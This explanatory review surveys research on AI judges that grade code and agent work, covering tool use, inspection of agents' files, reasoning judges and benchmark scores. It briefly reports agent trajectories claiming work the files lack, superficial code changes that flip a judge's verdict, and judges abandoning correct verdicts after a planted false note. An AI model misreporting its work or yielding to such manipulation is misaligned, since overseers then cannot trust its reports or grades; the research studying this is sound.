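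On Java code, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo both marked down human functions heavily, with scores of −0.47 and −0.72 respectively. GPT-4 Turbo showed a small self-preference, scoring 0.41 for its own functions and 0.19 to 0.35 for those of the other models. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed none, scoring 0.13 for its own and 0.00 to 0.14 for the others'.

The negative scores are partly a result of how the measure works. The human functions are the benchmark's reference solutions, which should all pass the tests, so a judge can only underrate them. Rejection rates for working code give a fairer comparison. GPT-4 Turbo's score of −0.47 means it rejected about 47 per cent of the human solutions, whereas it rejected 28 per cent of working Java functions overall. Part of the gap may be because people had solved every task, including those too difficult for the models, and solutions to difficult tasks are harder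 to check. The study's explanation is that human code looks less natural to a language model, which is plausible but untested.

Style can change a judge's verdict on code. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested judges on programs that looked different but behaved identically, and found that superficial changes could make a judge accept a faulty program it had rejected before. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's programs may differ slightly in style from GPT-4's.

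The way the pairs were built therefore explains much of the result. In every pair, the working program came from the benchmark, had the benchmark's style and was compared with code from an OpenAI model. A general preference for model-like code fits the evidence better than self-preference, and family preference may add to it. Pairs in which GPT-4 wrote the working program and a person wrote the faulty one would help to separate these causes. If the judges did much better than chance on those pairs, they would be favouring GPT-4's code whether or not it worked.

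### What code execution changed

With code execution, the judge chose the working program in 71 or 72 per cent of the pairs, a gain of 34 points for the ArenaHard judge. A judge choosing at random would score 50 per cent, so the ArenaHard judge could gain about 12 of those points by ignoring whatever made the faulty code attractive. It would need evidence about which program works to gain the other 22.

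Findeis and colleagues conclude that their system doesn't share the other judges' preference for the faulty code. The data show only that test results outweighed any such preference on most pairs. The model that makes the final decision still reads both programs, so the preference could decide the verdict when the tests are inconclusive. The remaining 28 or 29 per cent of verdicts all favour GPT-4's faulty program, but any error on these pairs would do so.

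Many of these errors probably arise because the interpreter lacks the competition's official tests and relies on newly written ones, which can miss failures that occur only on very large inputs.

### When the ordinary judge is already right

The same tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points on easy coding problems, the RewardBench pairs based on a set of short programming exercises called HumanEval. Ordinary judges running on GPT-4-type models were already right on more than 97 per cent of these pairs. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the code-execution process adds noise.

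Even a modest amount of noise could do this. Suppose a judge is right on 97 of 100 pairs. If tools correct all three wrong verdicts but spoil one in ten of the right ones, accuracy falls to about 90 per cent. If the judge is right on only 38 of 100 pairs, spoiling one in ten of the right verdicts adds about four errors, but there are 62 wrong verdicts to correct.

The domain assessment does not prevent this, because easy coding answers also contain code that the judge could run. A better rule would consider both whether a tool applies and whether the ordinary judge is likely to be wrong.

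The assessment is more useful for general conversation and safety questions, where there is mostly nothing for the tools to check. On 1,554 such pairs from RewardBench, the system reverted to the ordinary judge 73.9 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points for every ordinary judge except GPT-3.5 Turbo, for which it rose slightly. But the loss is concentrated in the 26 per cent of pairs on which the system used a tool, so a drop of 2 points overall would mean a drop of nearly 8 points on those pairs.

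Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 of these pairs on which the system had used a tool and given the wrong verdict. In nine cases it had chosen the wrong tool. For example, when a request was dangerous, the system should have chosen the refusal, but it sometimes fact-checked both answers and chose the more accurate one. In 18 cases the ordinary judge was wrong as well, so the tools had failed to fix an existing weakness. Six cases belong to both groups, so choosing the wrong tool may have caused only three errors that the ordinary judge would have avoided. The other nine failures had various causes.

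The researchers looked only at failures, so the 30 pairs can't show how often the tools corrected a wrong verdict. All 30 also come from the conversation and safety questions, so they don't explain the errors on code, maths or long factual answers. To address the failures in these pairs, Findeis and colleagues recommend running each tool only in a narrow domain where it is very likely to help, and propose a separate tool to recognise requests that a model should refuse.

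### Evidence from newer models

All the judges in the study belong to the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations. Newer models need less help with many of these tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scores so high on JudgeBench that a tool has little left to correct. Newer models may also use tools more reliably. Findeis and colleagues found that early prototypes with more freedom to decide what to check were too unreliable, but they expected more capable models to make such designs practical. Needing less help would shrink the benefit of tools, while using them more reliably would increase it, so the gains measured in 2025 are a poor guide to how much a current judge would gain.

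You et al. compared later systems, but mostly ones that run on small models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their results help interpret a puzzling finding from the 2025 study. Findeis et al. tested Themis, an earlier reward model with access to tools, and it scored between 48.0 and 49.5 per cent, no better than guessing. They thought their own set-up might be at fault, partly because Themis's code tool needs ready-made unit tests. You et al. also found Themis close to 50 per cent on two of their three benchmarks and at 52 per cent on the third, so a mistake specific to the first team is a less likely explanation.

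*AJ-Bench* (2026) uses more recent models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and reports that judges with tools outperform those without. Its tasks differ, however, because the judge has to inspect the environment in which an agent worked.

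## Letting the judge inspect the files, databases and pages an agent worked on

A judge with access to the files or database that an agent changed can check the result instead of relying on the agent's report.

One task in *AJ-Bench* asks an agent to read every file in a folder and list each 2024 date it finds, in order, in a new file called timeline.txt. In the record of one attempt, the agent lists the folders, opens the files, writes timeline.txt and reports that it has finished, and nothing looks wrong. But suppose one of the logs mentions an experiment in May 2024 and the agent overlooked it. The record shows that the agent opened the log, but not what the log contained, so a judge that reads only the record can't notice the omission. A judge with access to the folder can compare the log with timeline.txt.

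### DevAI and the first Agent-as-a-Judge

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) coined the term "Agent-as-a-Judge" in their paper of the same name. They built DevAI, a set of 55 small software tasks with 365 requirements in total. One task is to write a script that hides the word "FUTURE" in images and saves them at a given resolution in a given folder. Three agent systems, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted every task using GPT-4o, with a 30-minute limit.

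Three people then decided which requirements each system had met. Pairs of them disagreed on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of the requirements, so they debated these until they reached a consensus, which serves as the ground truth.

The judge checks one requirement at a time. It maps the project's structure, locates the files the requirement refers to, reads them, retrieves relevant steps from the agent's trajectory if one is available, and asks a language model whether the evidence satisfies the requirement. None of this involves running the project's code.

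The table shows how often each judge agreed with the consensus. The first column of figures, calculated from the study's results, is for a judge that marks every requirement as unmet without checking.

| Agent graded | Fails everything (%) | Ordinary judge, no trajectory (%) | Ordinary judge, with trajectory (%) | Inspecting judge, no trajectory (%) | Inspecting judge, with trajectory (%) | One person, average (%) |
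|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 77.9 | 84.2 | 68.9 | 88.5 | 92.1 | 89.3 |
| GPT-Pilot | 55.2 | 65.3 | 71.9 | 83.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 |
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 60.4 | 70.8 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 85.7 |

The inspecting judge did better in every comparison, and its lead was largest on OpenHands, at 19 to 30 points. MetaGPT met so few requirements that even a judge that failed everything would reach 78 per cent agreement. When the ordinary judge also received MetaGPT's trajectories, its agreement fell below that level and it passed more requirements, presumably because the trajectories described work that the files didn't contain.

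Zhuge and colleagues conclude that their judge is about as reliable as a human expert. The comparison slightly favours the human raters, because each of them helped to shape the consensus they were measured against. But the three raters were also authors of the paper, and two of them wrote that they had judged the code without running it. The consensus therefore partly reflects what people can tell from reading files, which is also how the judge works. Both could wrongly pass a program that looks right but crashes. For the conference version, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had ten more experts rate seven of the tasks. Their majority verdict matched the consensus 95 per cent of the time, so the three raters' verdicts don't seem to have been idiosyncratic.

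### More modules didn't always help

The researchers added the modules one by one and measured agreement on OpenHands' work. Agreement was 65.0 per cent with only the final question to the language model. Adding a map of the project raised it to 76.0 per cent, reading files raised it to 82.2, and locating the right files raised it to 90.4.

The other modules lowered agreement or made no difference. A module that searched the code for relevant snippets reduced agreement to 86.1 per cent, and a better search method recovered less than half of the loss. The researchers dropped this module and one that let the judge plan its own checks. They also dropped one that stored earlier verdicts, because a mistake about one requirement could carry over to the next.

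Locating files added 8 points even though the projects were usually small enough for all their code to fit in a single prompt. So the judge benefits from seeing only the right file, as well as from having access to it. The order in which the researchers added the modules may have affected how much each one seemed to contribute, and they chose the final combination using the same data they used to report its success.

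The inspecting judge cost $30.58 in model fees and took 118 minutes. The ordinary judge took 11 minutes but cost almost as much, $29.63, because it could not select what to read. The three people took 86.5 hours, which would cost $1,297.50 at the researchers' assumed wage of $15 an hour for an AI expert. The saving would be much larger at a realistic wage.

### What AJ-Bench contains

DevAI covers only software projects. Shi, Wang and colleagues released *AJ-Bench* in April 2026 to test inspecting judges on a wider range of work. It has 155 tasks and 516 trajectories in three domains.

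| Domain | Tasks | Trajectories | What the judge can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 61 | 183 | A web browser, with 22 tools |
| Data systems | 42 | 229 | 14 tools for files, 9 for a Postgres database |
| Graphical interfaces | 52 | 104 | 15 tools, such as clicking, typing and viewing an earlier step |

The search tasks ask for information, such as three films that opened on the same day in China and the United States. For these tasks, the benchmark uses "trajectory" to mean a written answer with links from a commercial research tool made by Google, xAI or Perplexity. The judge checks one item of the answer at a time, for example by opening the linked page to confirm a film's release date.

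In the other two domains, the researchers replay the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the files, database or desktop as the agent left them. The judge then receives the task, the record of actions and access to the rebuilt environment. The graphical tasks involve PowerPoint, Word and Excel documents, and each trajectory runs on its own cloud machine. The judge can type and drag as well as look, so it could in principle change the document it is grading.

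The labels are more reliable in some domains than in others. For files and databases, scripts check the final state, and a person then reviews the result. For the graphical tasks, scripts compare the document with a correct version, and a person inspects every trajectory. Most search labels come from annotators who wrote a rubric for each answer and applied it. The exceptions are the 27 answers to "wide" search tasks, which ask for long lists of facts. Their labels are majority votes by six language models, so a judge's score on those answers partly measures whether it agrees with other models.

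### A gain of about 13 points

Shi and colleagues tested thirteen models as ordinary judges. Because of cost, they tested only two of them, GPT-5 mini at its low reasoning setting and DeepSeek-V3.2, with tools on the full benchmark. The scores are F1, with success as the positive class, averaged over three runs.

| Tasks | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, with tools |
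|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep search | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Database | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| PowerPoint | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Word | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Excel | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

The average gain is 13.4 points for GPT-5 mini and 12.9 for DeepSeek. These averages weight each row equally, so the three kinds of office document count for three-sevenths of each average, though they make up only a fifth of the trajectories. Weighted by the number of trajectories, the average gain is about 9.5 points for GPT-5 mini and 13.7 for DeepSeek.

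The researchers' claim that their tool-using judges outperform the best ordinary ones holds for DeepSeek but not for GPT-5 mini, which scored 72.4 with tools, below the 75.0 that Gemini 3 Pro scored without any. A stronger model can sometimes make up for a lack of access, at least on tasks where the record contains enough clues.

Four more models took a smaller test on wide search, files and PowerPoint. Tools raised their scores in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on files fell from 69.8 to 62.7.

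Some of the individual figures are very uncertain. There are only 24 Word trajectories, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for DeepSeek with tools on PowerPoint runs from 67 to 99. The confidence intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs, so they understate how much the scores might change with different tasks.

### Tools mostly rescued good work

*AJ-Bench* reports separately how often judges accept failures and how often they reject successes. For DeepSeek, inspection usually changed how often it rejected successes more, although the timeline example suggests that inspection should mainly catch failures that look like successes.

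| Tasks | Failures wrongly passed, no tools (%) | Failures wrongly passed, with tools (%) | Successes wrongly failed, no tools (%) | Successes wrongly failed, with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 44.3 | 40.6 | 30.2 | 17.4 |
| Deep search | 20.6 | 36.1 | 49.3 | 17.4 |
| Files | 49.8 | 49.3 | 30.5 | 8.6 |
| Database | 69.8 | 56.6 | 11.4 | 6.4 |
| PowerPoint | 11.1 | 11.1 | 54.0 | 20.6 |
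| Word | 38.9 | 27.8 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| Excel | 33.3 | 19.3 | 28.1 | 21.1 |

DeepSeek passed about half of the failed attempts both with and without access to the files. Its improvement on those tasks came from accepting successful attempts that it had previously rejected. On deep search, it passed more bad items with a browser than without one. Tools did help GPT-5 mini catch failures on some tasks. In Excel, they cut the share of failed attempts it passed from 37 to 9 per cent.

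F1 makes this hard to see because a lenient judge can score well on it. About half of the trajectories are successes, so a judge that passed everything would score between 62 and 67 on the files, database and office tasks. Without tools, GPT-5 mini scored less than that on four of the five.

Leniency alone doesn't explain the gain, though. Tools also raised the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, which would be 50 per cent for a judge that passed everything. On these five kinds of task, the average rose from about 60 to 74 per cent for GPT-5 mini and from 65 to 76 for DeepSeek.

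Differences in the prompts may explain part of the pattern. In the search tasks, both judges have instructions to reject any claim they can't verify, and the ordinary judge must often do so because it has no browser. In the office tasks, the tool-using judge has instructions to trust clear indicators on the screen, to accept any method that achieves the goal, and to look through every relevant sheet or slide before failing an attempt. The ordinary judge's prompt is much shorter and lacks this advice. With it, the ordinary judge might also have failed fewer successful attempts.

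### Evidence, extra calls or longer reasoning

A tool-using judge sees new evidence, makes more model calls and writes more reasoning than an ordinary judge. Any of these could raise its score.

Longer reasoning seems to matter least. With tools, GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. DeepSeek scored 77.3 without its thinking mode and 77.1 with it. Judges with tools therefore gained little from more reasoning. Shi and colleagues didn't vary the reasoning effort of judges without tools, so these comparisons don't show how much those judges would gain.

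They also varied the limit on how many turns DeepSeek could take. Scores rose with the limit on every kind of task they tried, most steeply when the limit was low. They attribute this to the extra information, which is likely, but each turn also gives the judge another model call. Separating the two effects would require giving an ordinary judge the same number of calls to reread the record or vote on the verdict. Neither *AJ-Bench* nor DevAI includes this control. In DevAI, though, the two kinds of judge cost almost the same, so a larger budget for model calls probably doesn't explain the inspecting judge's lead there.

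The office tasks are the clearest sign that new evidence matters. In one, the agent had to move an image to the right side of a slide. The record consists of clicks and a drag between two points on the screen, which doesn't establish whether the image moved. The judge looked up the positions of the objects on the slide and found that the image's horizontal coordinate had changed from 364 before the drag to 930 afterwards, past the middle of the slide at about 834.

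However, the judge got some of this evidence from stored snapshots of the agent's steps. An evaluator could paste the last snapshot into an ordinary judge's prompt, much as Lù and colleagues did with screenshots from web agents. *AJ-Bench* doesn't test this simpler option, so it can't show how much of the gain requires a live environment.

The software that runs the judge also affects its scores. Switching to ReAct, a common design in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action, lowered GPT-5 mini's PowerPoint score from 76.3 to 64.9 and raised DeepSeek's from 83.1 to 95.2. On wide search, GPT-5 mini with ReAct scored 51.1, almost 10 points lower than with no tools.

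### Mistakes with the evidence in hand

Shi and colleagues sorted DeepSeek's mistakes into four types: not calling a necessary tool, calling the wrong one, misreading its output, and reasoning badly from correct evidence. The last two account for about 93 per cent of its mistakes on files and 94 per cent on deep search. On PowerPoint, it failed to call a necessary tool in about 22 per cent of cases.

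In one case, the agent had to fix a bug in a neural network. One layer was set to take 256 inputs instead of 512, although it receives two sets of 256. The agent changed an unrelated line. The judge read the whole file and followed the agent's change through the code, but never checked the layer's input size. The researchers classify this as misreading the output, though it could equally be a failure to choose the right check. Running the network might have exposed the fault immediately.

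Another task was to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder. The agent left one copy of each in place. The judge found all seven pairs, considered whether "all files" included the remaining copies, and decided that the agent's reading was defensible. The benchmark's script requires every copy to be moved. The judge had the relevant facts, and its mistake, if it was one, was in interpreting the instruction.

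In a third case, the judge correctly found that a required file didn't exist, but the system recorded a pass. The judge may have run out of tokens before giving a final verdict, or the software may have extracted the wrong verdict.

### The cost of looking

*AJ-Bench* reports that judging with tools takes substantially more resources, but gives no figures for tokens or time. The timeline example helps explain why it takes more, since the judge took 22 steps to check the result of the agent's four tool calls.

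The number of input tokens can grow faster than the number of steps, because the model usually receives the whole history again at each step. If the task and record take up x tokens and each step adds k more, a judge that takes n steps processes about nx + kn(n − 1)/2 input tokens. With x = 5,000, k = 1,000 and n = 22, the total is 341,000 tokens, compared with 5,000 for a single reading. Providers often charge less for repeated text, so the difference in price is smaller. In the search tasks, the judge also makes extra model calls to summarise long web pages, and in the office tasks the evaluator must pay for the cloud machines.

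To save money, an evaluator could inspect only the cases in which an ordinary judge is unsure, plus a random sample of those it confidently passes. Without the sample, the evaluator would miss attempts that the judge confidently passes because the record looks fine.

### Live websites and borrowed tasks

The search results may be hard to reproduce because the judge works on live websites. If a page changes or goes offline after the annotators label an answer, a judge that follows its instructions may reject a claim that was correct. The researchers left out questions about shopping and travel, where prices and links change quickly, but they acknowledge connection problems can still affect the results.

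Most of the tasks come from four existing benchmarks: Mind2Web 2, WideSearch, MCPMark and OSWorld. Recorded attempts at MCPMark and OSWorld tasks were already public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. The task selection also favours judges that inspect the result, because Shi and colleagues removed office tasks with subjective requirements or unstable screens and kept those with a visible final state that a person could verify. Much real work has no such state, or has one that an evaluator can't safely rebuild, for example after an agent has sent an email or made a payment.

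## Longer reasoning and tool use compared on the same questions

A judge that reasons for longer may not need tools if the text contains the evidence. Longer reasoning is simpler to set up than a code interpreter or a rebuilt desktop, and o3-mini's gains on JudgeBench suggest it can work. Several teams have trained judges to reason at length before they decide.

### How reasoning judges are trained

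In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters in two stages. First, a stronger model such as o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet received a question, two answers and the correct verdict, and wrote reasoning to support that verdict. The judges learned to imitate about 8,700 of these explanations. Since the stronger model knew the verdict beforehand, some explanations may be rationalisations.

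The second stage is reinforcement learning. The judge compares new pairs and receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. It makes several attempts at each pair, and training raises the probability of attempts that score above the group's average. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a judge that reaches the right verdict by a bad argument gets the same reward as one that reasons well.

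RM-R1 first classifies the question. For mathematics, code and other problems with a correct answer, it solves the problem itself and then compares the two answers with its own. For conversation, it writes and justifies a weighted rubric, then applies it to both answers. Versions built on a model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason skip the first stage.

RRM, the judge introduced in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), learns through reinforcement learning alone, without example reasoning to copy. *Think-RM* (2025) fine-tunes its judge on long chains of reasoning before reinforcement learning. Neither judge uses tools.

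### TIR-Judge, a judge trained to run code

In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues trained TIR-Judge, a judge that uses a Python interpreter. TIR stands for "tool-integrated reasoning". At each step, the judge writes reasoning and code, the interpreter runs the code, and the judge reads the output before continuing. It repeats this until it gives a verdict.

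In one example from the TIR-Judge paper, a user asks for a letter to a friend written only in capitals, with at least 40 uses of the letter O. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of Python to count the Os and check the capitals. Response A had 58 Os and was all in capitals, while response B had 60 Os but some lower-case letters, so the judge correctly chose A. Qwen3-8B, the model TIR-Judge was built from, tried to count by reading. It overlooked the lower-case letters and found 23 Os in A and 20 in B, yet chose B partly because B supposedly had more Os.

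The reward for each attempt is R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 × 1[R_t = 1 and R_f = 1]). R_c is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. R_t is 1 if the code runs without errors and the judge makes no more than three calls, and R_f is 1 if the output has the required format. A right verdict therefore gets a reward of 1 if R_t and R_f are both 1 and 0.1 otherwise, while a wrong verdict gets 0.

On safety and general conversation, R_f also requires the judge not to use the interpreter. This trains the judge when not to use the tool, which the prompted systems described earlier often got wrong. But Xu and colleagues decided in advance which subjects don't need code, so the judge did not learn this distinction on its own.

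The main version, TIR-Judge-Zero, is trained without imitating a stronger model. After a first round of reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled four judgments per question, discarded those with a wrong verdict or faulty code, and kept the shortest or the one with the fewest tool calls. They fine-tuned the original model on the remaining judgments and then ran reinforcement learning again. A second version, which first imitated Gemini 2.5 Flash, did about as well.

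### The same training with the interpreter switched off

To find out what the interpreter contributes, Xu and colleagues also trained a text-only judge with reinforcement learning on the same data. The judge with the interpreter was more accurate on reasoning problems and on instructions like the one about the letter, but slightly worse on conversation and safety.

This is the fairest comparison available between tools and text-only reasoning, because the starting model and the data are the same. It may still underrate reasoning, because Xu and colleagues left Qwen3's built-in thinking mode off and capped each judgment at 8,192 tokens, which probably made the text-only judge a weaker reasoner than it could have been. Running a three-line program can replace a long count by hand, and they report that TIR-Judge takes no longer than the reasoning judges they compared it with, partly because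 its training favoured short judgments.

### Eight systems on three benchmarks

The revised survey by You and colleagues puts five agentic judges beside three reasoning judges. Besides TIR-Judge and Themis, the agentic group contains:

- Agentic Reward Modeling, which adds the results of fact-checks and programmatic checks to an ordinary reward model's score.
- VerifiAgent, which checks a solution for completeness and consistency and then picks a search engine, a Python interpreter or a theorem prover to test it.
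- Multi-Agent Verification, which has several models each check a different aspect of an answer and adds up their approvals. It doesn't use outside tools, so its scores say little about them.

The survey compares the systems on three sets of answer pairs: JudgeBench, RewardBench and RM-Bench. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs on conversation, safety and reasoning, including code and mathematics. RM-Bench has 1,237 pairs on similar subjects. Its errors are subtle and its answers vary in style, so a judge can't rely on presentation.

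| System | Approach | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge 8B | Trained to run code | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 (probably 72.0) |
| Agentic Reward Modeling | Reward model with added checks | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Several verifiers, no tools | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Prompted to choose tools | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis 7B | Trained to call tools | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
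| Think-RM 7B | Reasoning only | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RM-R1 7B | Reasoning only | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |
| RRM 7B | Reasoning only | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |

You et al. conclude that agentic judges are not uniformly better than reasoning judges. On RM-Bench, TIR-Judge beats the best reasoning judge by almost 10 points, but the other four agentic systems score below all three reasoning judges. On JudgeBench, RM-R1 and RRM appear to score slightly higher than TIR-Judge.

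The survey's JudgeBench score for TIR-Judge looks like a copying error. Its RewardBench and RM-Bench scores are those of the 8-billion-parameter judge that compares two answers. But the JudgeBench score of 66.7 and the four subject scores behind it match the ones Xu and colleagues report for a judge half that size, which was trained to imitate Gemini and grades answers one at a time. The larger judge scored 72.0, which puts it 4.3 points ahead of RM-R1 instead of 1 point behind.

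The correction also reverses the result on code. The survey gives TIR-Judge 70.7 per cent on JudgeBench's coding pairs and RM-R1 71.4, but the larger TIR-Judge scored 73.2. The two may still have got the same number of pairs right, since the percentages fit 30 out of 41 for TIR-Judge and 30 out of 42 for RM-R1. TIR-Judge's other subject scores also fit totals that are one pair short. Its overall lead is about a dozen pairs out of 350, which could be chance.

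These JudgeBench scores can't be compared with most of the earlier ones, because Xu and colleagues show each pair only once, in a random order, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

### How much of the lead comes from the base model

The survey's table doesn't show how well each judge performed before it was trained or given tools. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B as an ordinary judge, and it scored 77.9 per cent on RM-Bench, higher than all three smaller reasoning judges. So 4.0 points of TIR-Judge's 9.8-point lead over Think-RM existed before any training or tool use.

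The subject scores help to separate the effect of code from the effect of a better model.

| Judge | Chat (%) | Mathematics (%) | Code (%) | Safety (%) | RM-Bench average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no tools or extra training | 78.6 | 82.9 | 61.6 | 88.6 | 77.9 |
| TIR-Judge 8B | 80.1 | 91.9 | 69.0 | 93.9 | 83.7 |
| Think-RM 7B | 69.3 | 76.0 | 56.5 | 93.7 | 73.9 |
| RM-R1 7B | 64.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 | 85.3 | 72.4 |
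| RM-R1 32B | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 | 83.9 |

TIR-Judge leads the best of the smaller reasoning judges in each subject by 12.3 points on code, 10.8 on chat and 8.0 on mathematics. The lead on chat can't come from running code, and Qwen3-8B achieves most of that lead without any training.

TIR-Judge scored 9.0 points higher than Qwen3-8B in mathematics and 7.4 higher in code, but only 1.5 higher in chat, which is roughly the pattern to expect if the interpreter helped. It also scored 5.3 points higher on safety, where its training discouraged tool use, so training alone can produce gains of that size. The subject scores therefore can't show how much of the improvement in mathematics and code comes from running programs.

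Results on JudgeBench were similar. TIR-Judge scored about 7 points higher than Qwen3-8B in both mathematics and code, and 8.3 points higher on reasoning puzzles, where a program can work through all the possibilities. It scored only 0.6 points higher on knowledge questions, where an interpreter doesn't supply missing facts and the training didn't either.

### Larger reasoning judges and exact counting

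TIR-Judge's advantage over reasoning judges mostly disappears when the reasoning judges are larger. RM-R1 with 32 billion parameters scores about the same as TIR-Judge on RM-Bench (83.9) and 6.4 points higher on JudgeBench (78.4). But it has four times as many parameters as TIR-Judge, so reaching a given accuracy may still take less compute with tools.

The larger reasoning judges don't catch up on one kind of question. Xu and colleagues also used PPE Correctness, a set of answers to questions from established tests.

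| Questions | Qwen3-8B (%) | TIR-Judge 8B (%) | RM-R1 32B (%) | RRM 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions a program can check (IFEval) | 58.4 | 80.8 | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 80.2 | 94.0 | 95.4 | 94.3 |
| Short programs (MBPP-Plus) | 57.8 | 68.8 | 74.6 | 72.8 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 57.3 | 58.5 | 65.2 | 68.4 |

The first row covers requirements such as using a letter at least a certain number of times. On these, TIR-Judge scores 17.5 points higher than the better 32B judge. Exact counting is difficult for language models, but a program does it perfectly.

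Some of this lead may come from the training data, because TIR-Judge's included more than 3,000 pairs about checkable instructions, while RM-R1's came from general preferences, code and mathematics. But the experiment without the interpreter used the same training data, and the judge with code still did better on instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not have this extra training, and its score on this row rose from 75.0 to 84.0 per cent when it could run code.

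In mathematics, long reasoning seems to be a good substitute for running code. The result on short programs is more surprising, since running a program tests directly whether it works. However, the test exposes a fault only if the judge chooses an input on which the program fails, and a larger model may be better at spotting the fault by reading than a small one is at writing such a test.

Tools didn't help Gemini on every test. With them, its score on RM-Bench's coding pairs fell from 80.0 to 69.5 per cent. Xu and colleagues attribute such losses to a limit on tool calls, which Gemini sometimes used up without reaching a verdict. The drop may therefore reflect that limit more than the value of running code.

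### Why the other agentic systems scored so low

VerifiAgent and Multi-Agent Verification both ran on Qwen3-8B, so their scores can be compared with the plain model's. Because both mainly check answers one at a time, the fairest baseline is Qwen3-8B grading each answer separately. This baseline scored 69.3 per cent on RM-Bench and 64.9 per cent on JudgeBench. VerifiAgent scored 60.4 and 45.5 per cent respectively, and Multi-Agent Verification scored 66.9 and 44.8 per cent.

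On RM-Bench, VerifiAgent did worse than plain Qwen3-8B mostly in subjects less suited to its checks. It scored higher in mathematics, 80.0 per cent to 74.7, but nearly 23 points lower on chat. Testing whether a solution is correct helps little when both replies are acceptable and one is merely better. This doesn't explain the JudgeBench results, where VerifiAgent got only 50.0 per cent of the mathematics pairs right and the plain model got 63.6.

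Ties may partly explain why two of the systems that You and colleagues ran scored below 50 per cent on JudgeBench. A system that counts approvals can't choose between two answers that both pass every check. Xu and colleagues give half a point for a tie between separately graded answers. You and colleagues' scores would be lower if they counted ties as errors.

The accuracy of Agentic Reward Modeling also depends on which models do the checks. Its underlying reward model alone scores 67.7 on RM-Bench. Adding checks by Llama 3 8B and a small Qwen coding model lowered the score to 64.9 in tests by You et al., while checks by Qwen3 raised it to 69.7 in tests by Xu et al. On the checkable instructions in PPE, where the programmatic checks apply directly, the system with Qwen3 scored 73.0 per cent and the reward model alone 58.0.

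Half of the survey's comparison also comes from a team with an interest in the result, Xu and colleagues. The scores for TIR-Judge and the three reasoning judges match those in their tables, while You and colleagues ran most of the tests of the other systems themselves. Xu and colleagues did use the reasoning judges' published prompts, and their RM-Bench scores for RM-R1 agree with those Chen and colleagues reported. Still, differences between the two halves of the table are less trustworthy than differences within the half that Xu and colleagues measured.

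### What a fixed pair of answers can test

The scores could mean that tools add little. Most of the agentic systems did worse than judges that only reason, and the one exception was built on a stronger model. Results from newer models further support this interpretation, since the best of them make few errors on JudgeBench for a tool to correct.

You et al. prefer a different explanation. They point out that these benchmarks reward judging preference and reasoning on fixed pairs, and only partly measure how well a judge searches for evidence. No pair depends on the state of a file or database, so the table provides no evidence for or against judges that inspect an agent's environment. *AJ-Bench* is much more relevant to such judges.

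This defence holds for inspecting files and websites but not for running code. An interpreter is well suited to checking mathematics, programs and instructions that involve counting, and a fixed pair of responses contains everything needed for those checks. The benchmarks are therefore a fair test of code execution, and they show a large advantage over long reasoning only for exact checks such as counting letters.

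JudgeBench's knowledge questions sometimes depend on a fact the judge lacks, which a search could supply. But Agentic Reward Modeling, VerifiAgent and Themis, all designed to look things up, scored between 41.6 and 54.8 per cent on them, while plain Qwen3-8B scored 64.4 per cent when it graded each answer separately. These systems have too many other weaknesses for their scores to show that search is useless, but the scores don't support the idea that it helps on these questions.

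Fixed pairs also don't test a common use of judges, picking the best of many answers. Xu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B write 16 answers to each of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. TIR-Judge picked a correct answer for 13 problems, and the 7B version of RRM did so for 8. When a stronger model, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, wrote the answers, both judges picked a correct one for 25 problems, and taking the most common answer was correct for 26.

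## When a tool-using judge is told a false verdict beforehand

A judge's prompt often includes an opinion of the work, such as a reviewer's comment or the result of a preliminary check. Claims of authority can sway judges that have no tools. A judge that can open the files can check such claims, and *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this protects it. The paper found that judges often changed correct verdicts to match a false note, even after finding the evidence that refuted it.

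### Six readings of every attempt

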